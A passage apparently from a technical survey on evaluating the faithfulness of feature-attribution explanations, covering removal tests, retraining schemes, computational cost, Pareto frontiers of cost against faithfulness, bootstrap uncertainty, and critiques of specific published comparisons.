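The assumptions are awkward because the positions outside the smaller mask must add nothing to the model's output until the whole input is restored, yet some of those same positions must raise the output when the larger mask restores them. Vasu and colleagues call the assumptions idealised and add an experiment that doesn't need them. They built artificial masks in which a fixed share of positions came from a gradient ranking and the rest were random, then grew each mask from 5% to 60% of a video clip. Growing the masks raised insertion area by 16% when a tenth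 of the positions came from the ranking and by 61% when nine tenths did. Deletion area improved by 9% to 12%.

So deletion is less sensitive to mask size, but still affected by it. Some of the larger mask's gain on insertion may also be deserved, since at a fixed share it contains 12 times as many highly ranked positions. And Vasu and colleagues have a stake in the result, because their own method makes small masks, does well on deletion and often loses on insertion. The safest response is to compare masks of equal size.

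The proof doesn't apply to explainers that score every feature on a continuous scale, but a related effect occurs with them. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid size of one explainer on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A finer grid, which makes sharper maps, improved deletion scores, while a coarser one improved insertion scores. The paper uses this to explain why its own method leads on deletion and RISE leads on insertion.

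### Unnatural inputs

A more basic problem with every removal test is that it produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with grey patches or a sentence with most of its words missing. If the output falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the strangeness of the input.

A common reply is to remove features more gently, for example by blurring them, which looks more natural but may not remove the information. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges, because restoring an oval region of pixels on a plain canvas may lead a classifier to predict a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

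*Making Sense of Dependence* favors deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a black baseline. This reasoning holds for the first few removals. But a full deletion curve ends at that baseline, so much of its area also comes from unnatural inputs.

Comparison with random removal is another reply. If any altered input confuses the model, removing random words should do as much damage as removing the highlighted ones. DeYoung and colleagues printed average results for random scores beside their other results. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turned the idea into a statistical test. They keep the top 20% of words and remove or replace the rest. If s is the model's score for its prediction, they compute

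retention = (s(altered input) − s(empty input)) / (s(original) − s(empty input))

The same test is run on 50 random sets of the same size, and the win rate is the share of them that the explanation beats. In one illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty input 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives a score of 0.72, a retention of 0.79 and a win rate of 92%. Replacing the removed words with words from other reviews gives a score of 0.61, a retention of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

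The test covered seven language models, four English datasets and two explainers, which makes 56 settings. With deletion, the explanation had a win rate below 50% in 18 of them, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. The gradients often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, and the test counts a tie as a loss, so "worse than random" is too strong for some of them. But for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, a gradient explanation beat random words only 29.5% of the time, which makes it plainly misleading.

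The win rate also depended on how words were removed. For attention on Llama-3.2 and e-SNLI, it was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement words. For Qwen on the same dataset, it was about 77% with either method. Switching between deletion and replacement moved five of the 28 attention settings across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, and replacement did on long film reviews.

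They recommend reporting the results of both methods, treating agreement as strong evidence and a gap as a measure of uncertainty. This is sensible, though two methods can agree because they share a flaw. Replacing words keeps the text from getting shorter, but it can produce unnatural English such as "gorgeous a seductive an".

Raw scores can hide all this. In a further comparison on step-by-step reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty scored 120 settings with both comprehensiveness and their own test. The results differed in 53 settings, and in 49 of those only comprehensiveness was positive. In one, removing almost anything wrecked the output, so comprehensiveness was 0.95 out of 1 even though the explanation beat random selections just 19% of the time.

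### Retraining the model

A more radical reply is to let the model get used to the altered inputs. In *remove-and-retrain*, or ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, a researcher removes the highest-scoring fraction t of features from every example in the dataset, trains a new model on the result and measures its accuracy:

ROAR drop at t = accuracy of original model − accuracy of model retrained without the top fraction t

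One test of an explanation removes the input features it scores as most important, retrains the network on the altered data, and measures how far accuracy falls. A large drop suggests that the explanation is faithful. Because the network has been retrained on inputs with these gaps, the drop should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs. Many popular explainers did no better on this test than random scores.

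Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute much of that result to what they call the sign issue. ROAR removes features from the highest score down, so features with negative scores remain longest, and these can still be informative. An image patch may be evidence for two classes but favour the wrong one, in which case it lowers the probability of the right class and gets a negative score. Once the positive features are gone, that patch is among the most informative features left, and the retrained model learns to use it, so accuracy stays high and the explainer scores poorly.

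Even a perfect explainer can give part of the object itself a negative score this way. Classifiers usually turn raw class scores into probabilities with a softmax, so raising one class's score lowers the probabilities of the others. Suppose two classes both start at 50%, and a feature raises the correct class's raw score by 1 and the other's by 2. The correct class's probability falls to 27%, even though the feature supports that class.

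The simplest fix is to remove features in order of absolute score. In one example, Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the features, and this ordering produced the lowest accuracy, 6% below random removal, as one would expect if the explainer had found the relevant features. But this ordering doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If x₁ and x₂ always have the same value in the training data, a model retrained without x₁ can get the same information from x₂.

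They prefer to reverse the test by keeping only the top features, retraining on those, and counting high accuracy as good. In this version, called *keep-and-retrain*, an explainer no longer has to find every useful feature. This repairs the test but also changes what it measures, which is now closer to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness.

A deeper problem with all these versions is that the retrained network is not the one that needed explaining, and it may rely on clues that the original did not use. Cai and colleagues reduce the problem by freezing the hidden layers and retraining only the last one. Basu and Chakraborty object to a similar method, F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes the model on altered inputs. They say it measures how faithful an explanation would be if the model could handle such inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know about the model as deployed. They are right about audits,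 but testing the deployed model leaves some unnatural inputs in the test.

### The cost of testing

Testing an explanation can take far more computation than producing it. Measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency at five sizes takes 11 model runs per input, including one on the original. Basu and Chakraborty's test takes at least 51 runs for each way of removing words, or 25,500 for the 500 examples they used per dataset. Computing exact Shapley values for 20 features takes about a million runs. Retraining takes even more computation because it requires explanations for the training data and a new model for every fraction removed. Cai and colleagues' version updates only the last layer and uses a tenth of the data for a tenth of the training passes, which makes it 100 times faster than full keep-and-retrain.

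Infidelity takes a lot of computation to measure because researchers usually estimate it from random perturbations, and a small sample gives noisy results. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) used 640 model evaluations to estimate it in *The Directed Prediction Change*. Their own test needs 40 and involves no randomness. On images of skin lesions, their test cut the mean running time from 4,925 seconds to 594, a speedup of 8.3 times, or 9.9 times by the median.

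The test is a modified removal test, and the modification corrects a real error. Consider the linear model f(x) = 2x at x = −1, with a baseline of 0. The gradient is 2, which correctly means that increasing x increases the output. Removing the feature moves x up from −1 to 0, so the output rises from −2 to 0. An ordinary deletion test expects the output to fall when a feature with a positive score disappears, so it counts this against the gradient. Iselborn and colleagues found that such tests rated the gradients of linear models barely above random scores, although the gradient of a linear model describes its local behaviour perfectly. Directed Prediction Change multiplies each change in output by two signs:

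directed change = sign of the feature's score × sign of the feature's movement × change in output

In the example, all three factors are positive. At x = 1, removal would lower both the feature and the output, so the two negative signs would cancel. A correct prediction therefore counts the same way whichever direction the feature moves.

Iselborn and colleagues' test uses the order and signs of the scores but not their sizes, so their claim that it measures the same property as infidelity with small perturbations is only partly true. For example, doubling every score in an accurate gradient would make its infidelity worse but leave its directed change the same. The test suits a first comparison of many explainers and settings, such as the 4,744 explanations in their study. If the sizes of the scores matter, researchers can then use infidelity to check the few that remain.

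Producing a gradient takes three passes. Testing it with directed change takes 40 runs, or 13 times as much computation, and testing it with 640 evaluations takes over 200 times as much. Someone choosing an explainer can run the test once, on a sample of inputs. Checking every explanation before using it would make the gradient slower than many of the methods it is supposed to replace.

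## Drawing the frontier from measurements

Researchers who compare explainers can change many details after seeing the results, so they should settle the important ones beforehand: the model, the inputs, the baseline, the features and the faithfulness test. If they fill masked regions with grey for one method and blur for another, a difference in scores may come from the fill rather than the explanations. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026), which concerns driving software, is a good example of a controlled comparison. It scores three methods on the same 1,000 samples, dividing the input into the same regions and masking them in the same way.

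A comparison can fix more than one test in advance. *GRAIL* (2026) scores explainers for time series under two ways of removing evidence: one that inserts a neutral filler and one that generates realistic replacements. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) likewise measures how its insertion and deletion scores change with the choice of perturbation. Each test gets its own frontier, because averaging the scores first would hide any method that does well on one test and badly on another.

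### From runs to a frontier

The next step is to run each method at several budgets to produce a curve instead of a single point. Doubling the budget each time covers a wide range with few runs. *ShaplEIG* (2026) compares Shapley estimators this way, giving its own method and every competitor the same number of model evaluations at each step, up to 512.

That comparison is fair if model evaluations take up most of the running time, but ShaplEIG also spends time deciding which coalition to evaluate next. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster version and compares it with other estimators given the same total time. On average, this version beats the best estimators that choose their coalitions in advance when each evaluation takes at least about a tenth of a second and several thousand evaluations are enough.

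More computation doesn't always improve a method's scores smoothly, and the effects of other settings are even less predictable. In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) found that varying the settings of SmoothGrad could change both faithfulness and robustness in unintuitive ways. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, and robustness is how little an explanation changes between similar inputs. It's therefore safer to plot every setting tried than to draw a line between the lowest and the highest.

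A method's agreement with its own full run is also a poor substitute for a faithfulness score, because the full run may itself be unfaithful. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) plots running time against how closely a method's top eight features match those from the full run. The agreement levels off when the method uses 20% to 40% of the data rows, which is useful for deciding when to stop.

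Finding the frontier then takes one pass through a sorted list:

1. Sort the candidates by cost, lowest first. If costs tie, put the most faithful first.
2. Keep the first candidate.
3. Go down the list and keep a candidate only if it is more faithful than every candidate kept so far.

Any candidate that fails the third step costs at least as much as one already kept and is no more faithful. If two candidates tie on both measures, the procedure keeps only one, even though neither dominates the other.

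The cost axis should be logarithmic, so that each tenfold increase takes up the same width. On a linear axis that extends to 5,000 passes, methods with three and 50 passes would nearly overlap. The frontier is best drawn as a staircase, because readers could take a sloping line to mean that methods exist between the measured points.

### The frontiers of the three-feature example

The procedure for the example from the earlier sections starts with this table, where lower is better in every column. The last column is the largest gap between a method's three scores and the corresponding Shapley values.

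| Candidate | Cost in passes | Deletion area | Largest error against Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 0.867 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 0.867 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, two steps | 6 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| Exact Shapley values | 8 | 0.667 | 0 |

On deletion area, the procedure keeps the gradient and skips leave-one-out, which has a higher cost and no lower area. It then keeps two-step integrated gradients and skips exact Shapley values, which only match its area. The frontier therefore consists of the gradient and two-step integrated gradients. The target region "cost at most 3, area at most 0.7" is empty because the gradient, the only candidate within the cost limit, has an area of 0.867.

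When faithfulness is measured by largest error, exact Shapley values join the frontier because they reduce the error from 0.25 to 0. Their error is necessarily 0 because this test measures distance from the exact Shapley values.

The region is empty only for these four candidates. A fifth method, which takes the gradient at the baseline instead of at the input, falls inside it. The derivatives at (0, 0, 0) are 1.5, 1.5 and 0.2, so x₁ and x₂ come first and the deletion area is 0.667. The method still takes three passes, which makes it the only method on the deletion frontier. However, its largest error is 1.0, the worst of the five.

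This trick is easy to find when the function is written out, but it's unlikely to work as well on a real network, because the gradient of a class score at a black image is the same for every photograph. Omitting DeepLIFT from the table is more serious. It gives the Shapley values in this example and needs about four passes, counting an extra run on the baseline. Adding it to the table's four candidates would leave only the gradient and DeepLIFT on each frontier.

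### Uncertainty about the frontier

A frontier measured on 500 inputs might look different on another 500. The bootstrap estimates how much it would vary. Researchers draw 500 inputs at random from the original 500, with replacement, then recompute every method's average cost and faithfulness and find the new frontier. They repeat this thousands of times. A method's inclusion frequency is the share of repetitions in which it is on the frontier.

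Every method must get the same draw each time. Otherwise one method may look better only because it got easier inputs.

Suppose method B takes more compute than method A and scores 0.05 higher on faithfulness for nine inputs but 0.40 lower for the tenth. Its average advantage is 0.005, so B is on the frontier. If we redraw ten inputs from this set with replacement, B keeps its advantage only if the tenth input appears at most once, which happens 74% of the time. The original plot would show B on the frontier with no sign that one input nearly removed it.

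*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) tests the stability of the frontier in a different field, methods for shortening the written reasoning of language models, using 10,000 paired draws for each benchmark. On HarmBench, a safety benchmark, the complete original frontier reappeared in only 30.8% of draws. But two of its members appeared in 91.2% and 99.8% of draws, and most of the instability came from other methods that occasionally joined the frontier. On another benchmark, the complete frontier reappeared in 95.3% of draws. Reporting how often each method appears on the frontier is therefore more informative than reporting only how often the whole set reappears.

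These frequencies can be misleading. If each method's compute is fixed, the method that uses the least has a frequency of 100%, however unfaithful it is. Two nearly identical methods can also alternate on the frontier, so that each has a frequency near 50% even though one of them is almost always there.

Explainers such as RISE and KernelSHAP add randomness of their own because they choose coalitions at random. A second stage of resampling can account for this randomness. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), also about language models, draws questions, then draws from the recorded attempts at each question, and solves for the frontier again in every repetition. The equivalent for explainers is to draw inputs and then draw from several runs of the explainer on each input.

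The bootstrap can also show where more measurement would help. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) estimates the probability that a candidate dominates a current member of the frontier and uses that probability to decide which candidates to evaluate again. Extra test inputs help most for methods close to the frontier.

None of this covers a change of model or baseline, or removes the advantage of trying many settings. If 50 settings are tried and their scores are noisy, some will reach the frontier by luck, so researchers should choose settings on one set of inputs and report scores on another.

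### Mixing methods across inputs

Someone with many inputs to explain can use a cheap method on some of them and a costly one on the others. If a random share p gets method B and the rest get method A,

average cost = (1 − p)·c(A) + p·c(B)

average faithfulness = (1 − p)·q(A) + p·q(B)

The mix therefore lies on the straight line between the two methods, or on a curve if the cost axis is logarithmic. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) proves the same result for the error and cost of language-model systems.

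Suppose many inputs behave like the one in the running example. Using the gradient on half of them and two-step integrated gradients on the other half gives an average cost of 4.5 and an average deletion area of 0.767. This mix falls in the region "cost at most 5, area at most 0.8", which contains none of the four candidates in the table. If the cost limit is 3 instead, mixing cannot put a point in the region, because any use of integrated gradients raises the average cost above 3.

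Some researchers allow for mixtures of agents or models when they draw the frontier. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) requires its cost-accuracy frontiers to be convex, so they include the lines between neighbouring agents. *A graphical analysis of cost-sensitive regression problems* (2012) discards any model that a mix of others would beat.

That rule is too strict for explanations if each one matters to somebody. On the largest-error test, using the gradient for 40% of inputs and exact Shapley values for the other 60% takes 6 passes on average, the same as two-step integrated gradients. The mix has an average error of 0.2, compared with 0.25 for integrated gradients, so the rule would discard integrated gradients. But the mix gives 40% of people an explanation with an error of 0.5, while the error of integrated gradients never exceeds 0.25. A lender would struggle to justify to its applicants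 why chance decided who got the less accurate explanations.

Choosing the inputs deliberately can give a better trade-off than the straight line. In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) used an amortised explainer on most inputs and did extra sampling on those where they expected it to fail. To identify those inputs, they tried measuring disagreement among 20 amortised explainers trained with different random seeds, and training a separate network to predict the explainer's error.

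On census data, the half of the inputs that looked safest had a mean squared error below 0.003, compared with 0.014 for all inputs. The second half must therefore have averaged about 0.025. Computing exact explanations for the second half would reduce the overall error to about 0.0015, while computing them for a random half would reduce it only to 0.007.

Switching from the amortised explainer to a slower method helps only if the slower method is more accurate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used a sampling method that had larger errors than the amortised explainer on two of their four datasets, so switching to it raised the average error. They solved this by taking a weighted average of the two explanations, with weights fitted on separate data. Inputs explained this way require the computation of both methods.

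### A published frontier: Sampling Owen

*Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) draws six frontiers, one for each combination of three datasets and two models. Its own method, Sampling Owen, is on four of them. The paper publishes every score and running time, and applying the sorting procedure above to its tables reproduces all six frontiers.

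Unlike most of the explanations discussed so far, theirs are global, with one list of scores for a whole dataset instead of one for each input. A coalition's value is the performance of a model trained from scratch on only its features, so every new coalition requires a training run. They measured performance with R² for models that predict a number and with F1, which combines precision and recall, for models that predict a class. With 15 features, exact Shapley values need 32,768 coalitions, which took about 12 minutes for LightGBM, a fast tree model, and 3.3 hours for TabM, a neural network.

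Sampling Owen starts from a formula that Guillermo Owen published in 1972. Every other feature joins a coalition with probability t, and the formula takes the average gain from adding feature i. Averaging that gain over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value of i. The method estimates the gain at 11 or 21 values of t and concentrates on very small and very large coalitions. There are few of these, and they can be reused for every feature, which reduces the number of training runs. Liu and colleagues prove that the extra weight on these coalitions makes the method an unbiased estimator of a related quantity rather than the Shapley value.

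They therefore judged it with a removal test, retraining the model after each removal. If bᵢ is the performance without the top i features, the score is

S = Σ 0.8ⁱ⁻¹ · (bᵢ₋₁ − bᵢ)

A higher score is better. The first drop in performance counts in full, the second counts 80% and the tenth only 13%. Without the factor of 0.8, the sum would equal the difference between the first and last performance, and the order of the removals in between would not matter. Liu and colleagues used only this factor, so a different factor could change the ranking of methods with similar scores.

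They plotted running time against 1/S, so that lower is better on both axes. This doesn't affect which methods dominate which, though it stretches the distances between low scores. The table compares Sampling Owen with a strong rival in each case:

| Dataset and model | Sampling Owen: S, time | Rival: S, time | Sampling Owen on frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength, LightGBM | 0.5319, 15 s | Exact Owen: 0.5320, 11.5 min | Yes |
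| Concrete strength, TabM | 0.4925, 259 s | Original ShapG: 0.4987, 144 s | No |
| Adult income, LightGBM | 0.0732, 58 s | Improved ShapG: 0.0721, 8 s | Yes |
| Adult income, TabM | 0.0543, 290 s | Improved ShapG: 0.0573, 43 s | No |
| Crime, LightGBM | 0.2014, 5.1 min | Original ShapG: 0.2033, 78 min | Yes |
| Crime, TabM | 0.2409, 28.5 min | Equal surplus: 0.2319, 61 s | Yes |

Sampling Owen was on the frontier in all three cases with the tree model but in only one of three with the neural network. In the other two neural network cases, a version of ShapG, which restricts its coalitions to related features, was both faster and more faithful. The combined count of four in six therefore makes Sampling Owen look better for neural networks than it was in these cases.

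On the crime task with TabM, the equal-surplus method, which ranks features by how well each one predicts on its own, came within 4% of Sampling Owen's score in about 1/28 of the time. The task is to predict a community's violent crime rate from features that include its assault and robbery rates. Individual features this close to the answer probably make a simple ranking look unusually good.

On the adult income classification task, Liu and colleagues calculated coalition values with F1 but measured the drops in the removal test with accuracy. Even the exact methods were therefore tested on a different quantity from the one they explained.

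A larger concern is that the methods on these plots explain different things. TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values from the structure of a single trained tree model. Its values describe how that model uses its features, while Sampling Owen's describe how well new models perform when trained without them. The removal test also retrains the model, which favours Sampling Owen, so TreeSHAP's low scores on the test are weak evidence that it misdescribes the model it was given. TreeSHAP is still on all three LightGBM frontiers because it is the fastest method. On the concrete data it took 0.11 seconds, enough time to train about five of the 32,768 models that the exact methods needed.

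Some methods are on the frontier by tiny margins. Exact Owen is on the first frontier because its score is 0.0001 higher than Sampling Owen's, though it took 47 times as much computing time. Exact Shapley values have the same score as Exact Owen but are off the frontier because they took about four seconds longer in a run of nearly 12 minutes. Liu and colleagues give one score for each method and case, with no error bars. Because the explanations are global, a bootstrap would have to resample the rows of the dataset and repeat the training, which would multiply an already long computing time.

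Liu and colleagues left SamplingSHAP out of the adult income plots because it took over three hours and would have made the figures hard to read. According to their tables, the omission doesn't change the frontier. With LightGBM, SamplingSHAP scored 0.0622 in 186 minutes, while FESP scored 0.0642 in two seconds. With TabM, Improved ShapG dominates SamplingSHAP. But a logarithmic axis would have fit it, and readers shouldn't have to check the tables to learn that the omission was harmless. SamplingSHAP does appear in other plots, and it is on the frontier for concrete strength with TabM.

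### Errors that create or hide gaps

A common error is to run each method at a single, untuned budget. *PhaseWin* (2026), which compares explainers for image models, runs RISE with 5,000 model evaluations and HSIC with 1,536. Both methods mask parts of the image. On one CLIP image classifier, HSIC has a higher insertion area than RISE (0.676 versus 0.636) and uses fewer evaluations, so it dominates RISE on that test. But HSIC could not dominate RISE run with 1,000 evaluations, because RISE would then use fewer evaluations than HSIC.

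The time-series study described earlier has the same limitation. Occlusion dominated integrated gradients with 32 steps, but integrated gradients with 10 steps would take about 30 passes, fewer than occlusion's 46. Researchers often tune their own method and leave competing methods at their default settings. Liu and colleagues chose the sample size for Sampling Owen by testing how the method performed. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) ran two competing methods only with their standard parameters.

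A region of the plot can look empty because a method was left out of the comparison. For the same CLIP classifier, *PhaseWin* reports an insertion area of 0.440 for the plain gradient and 0.649 for Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method designed for this type of network. Grad-ECLIP also beats RISE, which uses 5,000 evaluations. Without Grad-ECLIP, a reader would conclude that gradient methods fall far short of 0.6. Whether the region is empty also depends on the model, since Grad-ECLIP doesn't work on the other two classifiers in the comparison and no gradient method reaches 0.6 on them.

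*PhaseWin* leaves the cost blank for all the gradient methods because their software doesn't report comparable evaluation counts. Readers therefore can't use its tables to plot the points most likely to fall in the low-cost region. A cost estimate, labelled as one, would be better than a blank.

The paper also reports faithfulness divided by cost, but warns that this ratio can be high for poor explanations that take few evaluations. The ratio can be badly misleading, so it is no substitute for plotting faithfulness against cost. At three passes, for example, the plain gradient would have a ratio of about 1,470 on the paper's scale, compared with 9 for the paper's own method, which has an insertion area of 0.799.

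A gap between methods can also arise because they score different units. A gradient scores individual pixels, while a search method may rank 50 regions, so removing the "top 10%" means something different for each. *PhaseWin* handles this by combining pixel scores into scores for the same 50 regions, though this discards detail that a user might want. In the study of retrieved documents, the two competitors scored each document's influence on a whole answer, while the other methods scored its influence on each token (a word or part of a word). The researchers gave every token the same attribution for the two competitors, which were then at most half as faithful as the other methods. Much of that gap may reflect the difference in units.

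Averages can hide large differences between tasks. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) compared estimators on eight tasks with about 100 evaluations per feature. Its method, OddSHAP, had the best average rank but the lowest error on only four tasks. On a cancer dataset, OddSHAP's error was more than six times that of another estimator. A frontier based on average rank would leave that other estimator out.

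Papers rarely report how an explainer's error varies between inputs, so this variation is easier to miss. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show a restaurant review that a model classified as negative. The amortised explainer had an error of 0.31 on this review, against an average of 0.11 for the dataset. It missed the words "not amazing" and wrongly highlighted "Better than". A second frontier, drawn from the worst tenth of each method's explanations, would show whether a method with a good average often fails like this.

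## What published comparisons found

Published comparisons conflict on whether a fast explainer can be as faithful as a slow one. Their scores come from different tests, so a relative faithfulness threshold works better than a single fixed one. A study's target region is occupied if one of its fastest post-hoc methods scores about as well as the best slower one, and empty if all of the fastest methods score clearly worse. Some studies leave the question open because they measure something other than faithfulness or omit relevant methods.

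### A gap in time-series forecasting

*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, the source of the costs given earlier, measures both cost and faithfulness on the same forecaster. The researchers explained forecasts for 1,024 stretches of data from each of three datasets. ETTh1 contains hourly readings from electricity transformers, ETTm1 contains 15-minute readings from electricity transformers, and the third contains weather measurements.

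Their fidelity score is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, rescaled so that masking the whole input counts as a change of 1. An explanation scores near 1 if masking its top inputs changes the forecast as much as masking the whole input, and keeping only those inputs barely changes it.

| Method | Passes on ETTh1 | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 46 | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
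| Integrated gradients | 91 | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.768 |
| TIMING | 148 | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.771 |
| Dynamask | 500 optimisation steps | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.389 |
| Random scores | none | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |

The plain gradient took about 2.5 passes. On ETTh1 it scored at least about 0.58, since it was no more than 0.37 below the forecaster's built-in mask, which scored 0.950. It scored below occlusion but probably no worse than integrated gradients, which took 36 times as much compute. No method matched occlusion's score in fewer than 10 passes.

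On Weather, integrated gradients was more faithful than occlusion. It should also have needed less compute, though the researchers measured passes only on ETTh1. Occlusion hides one patch of one channel at a time, so it needs 56 runs for the seven channels of ETTh1 and 168 for the 21 channels of Weather, while the number of steps in integrated gradients doesn't depend on the number of channels. Integrated gradients therefore probably dominates occlusion on Weather, the reverse of the ETTh1 result.

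Extra compute did not always improve faithfulness. Dynamask scored far below occlusion on all three datasets. TIMING, a version of integrated gradients for time series, beat the original on ETTh1 only after tuning. With its default settings, it scored 0.404, against 0.567 for integrated gradients.

The set-up favoured occlusion in two ways. First, the forecaster has gates that are either open or closed, which gradients can't pass through, so the researchers computed gradients on a softened copy of the model but ran occlusion on the real one. Second, the gradient methods explained the overall size of the forecast, whereas occlusion measured how far the forecast moved, which is much closer to what the test measures.

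A second experiment did not use the removal test. The researchers generated series in which they knew which time steps affected the future, then measured how often an explainer scored such a step above an irrelevant one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Occlusion still outscored the gradient, but by a small margin. When the signal was a short pulse, occlusion scored 0.891, the gradient 0.846 and integrated gradients 0.839. In the two harder versions, occlusion led the gradient by about 0.05.

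This experiment also has a weakness, because the forecaster may not use the signal the researchers planted. In one version, they added a noisy copy of the pulse as a decoy, and under some training settings the forecaster relied on the decoy. A faithful explainer would then highlight the decoy and score lower as a result.

### The forecaster's built-in explanation

The forecaster's own mask scored 0.950, 0.923 and 0.848 on the three datasets, higher than every post-hoc method, and required no extra computation. The forecaster first removes each channel's average level, its scale and a learned repeating cycle, such as the daily pattern in electricity use. It splits what remains into patches of 12 time steps, and a small gate network opens or closes each patch. The final stage computes the forecast from the open patches, then adds the level, scale and cycle back. The open patches are the explanation,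 and they covered 14% to 20% of the input.

This is nearly faithful by construction, but a closed patch can still affect the forecast. The gate network uses every patch to select which ones to open, so a closed patch can change whether another patch is opened.

The test also favors the mask. To delete a patch, the researchers replace it with the value the forecaster uses for a closed patch, and for each input they test as many time steps as the mask has open. These are sensible ways to keep altered inputs realistic, but they test post-hoc methods under conditions based on the mask. The score can also reward an uninformative explanation. When the researchers removed the limit on open patches, the forecaster opened all of them and got a perfect score.

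Restricting the input raised the squared error by at most 3.5% over an unrestricted version on these three datasets. On a traffic dataset with 862 channels, the restricted model's squared error was 9% higher than that of TQNet, a leading forecaster without built-in explanations. Someone training a new forecaster may well accept this loss of accuracy.

### A gap when words are redundant

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, found another gap, between leave-one-out and Shapley estimators. System 1 models are language models that return a probability for each permitted answer in one forward pass instead of writing text. Delaunay explained the outputs of six of them and one ordinary language model on 60 examples from e-SNLI and 40 synthetic notes about emergency patients.

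KernelSHAP used up to 512 coalitions per explanation, while leave-one-out takes 45 runs on a 44-word note, about an eleventh as many. KernelSHAP and a variant that explains log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probability p were clearly more faithful than leave-one-out on comprehensiveness and deletion area. On the one model for which Delaunay drew full deletion and insertion curves, LIME also beat leave-one-out.

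One of the notes describes a man with "sudden facial droop and slurred speech". The model gave a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. Removing any single word lowered that by less than 0.01, because the remaining symptoms were enough to keep it high. Leave-one-out therefore ranked words by tiny differences, and its top five included "glasses" and "insistence". KernelSHAP ranked "slurred" first, "ambulance" second and "sudden" third. The symptoms are redundant, much like x₁ and x₂ in the three-feature example.

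Delaunay also planted rules in the instructions, such as an order to classify a note as urgent if it contained the word "saffron". The score is the share of trigger words that an explainer ranked at the top:

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger word | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| Either of two words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Any of three words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97–0.99 |
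| Both of two words | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |

Leave-one-out fails only where the triggers are redundant. If the rule needs both words, removing either one stops it from applying, so leave-one-out finds both. The explainers and models are the same for all four rules, but only two of the rules have an explainer that is highly faithful and uses little compute.

A test of plausibility would not have shown that leave-one-out was less faithful to the model than KernelSHAP. On e-SNLI, 59% of the top words from leave-one-out matched the words that people had highlighted, compared with 57% for KernelSHAP.

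Delaunay tested no gradient methods, partly because the software that runs these compressed models doesn't make gradients practical, so every candidate needed far more compute than a single gradient. Delaunay also didn't compare faithfulness at smaller KernelSHAP budgets. In the audit, KernelSHAP with 512 runs beat leave-one-out with about 45, but KernelSHAP with only 45 well-chosen coalitions might also have beaten it.

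### A low-cost method that matched SHAP

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, proposes a method that takes little more compute than gradient times input and did as well as SHAP, or better, at ranking features on three synthetic tasks. It starts by computing the gradient g for every training input and averaging the products of its entries:

M = average of g·gᵀ over the training inputs

M records which features the model responds to and which of those responses occur together. Katakam breaks M into independent directions (its eigenvectors) and drops any whose strength is below 1% of the strongest, leaving a simplified matrix M′. To explain an input x with baseline b, the method computes

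score of feature j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · (g·M′)ⱼ

Without M′, this is gradient times input measured from a baseline. Multiplying by M′ amplifies responses that are common in the training data and suppresses rare ones.

Each task has 20 features, of which only five or six affect the correct answer. Katakam trained a small network on each and compared the explainers' rankings with rankings derived from the formula that generated the data. The table gives the rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the time for 1,000 test inputs:

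| Method | Linear task | Sparse nonlinear task | Interaction task | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.02–0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 33 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 14–15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.01 |

AGOP-IxG was the only method that was both fast and highly faithful. The next most faithful method that ran in under a tenth of a second, gradient times input, was less faithful than SHAP on all three tasks. Integrated gradients took about 200 times as long as gradient times input but was only about as faithful on both nonlinear tasks.

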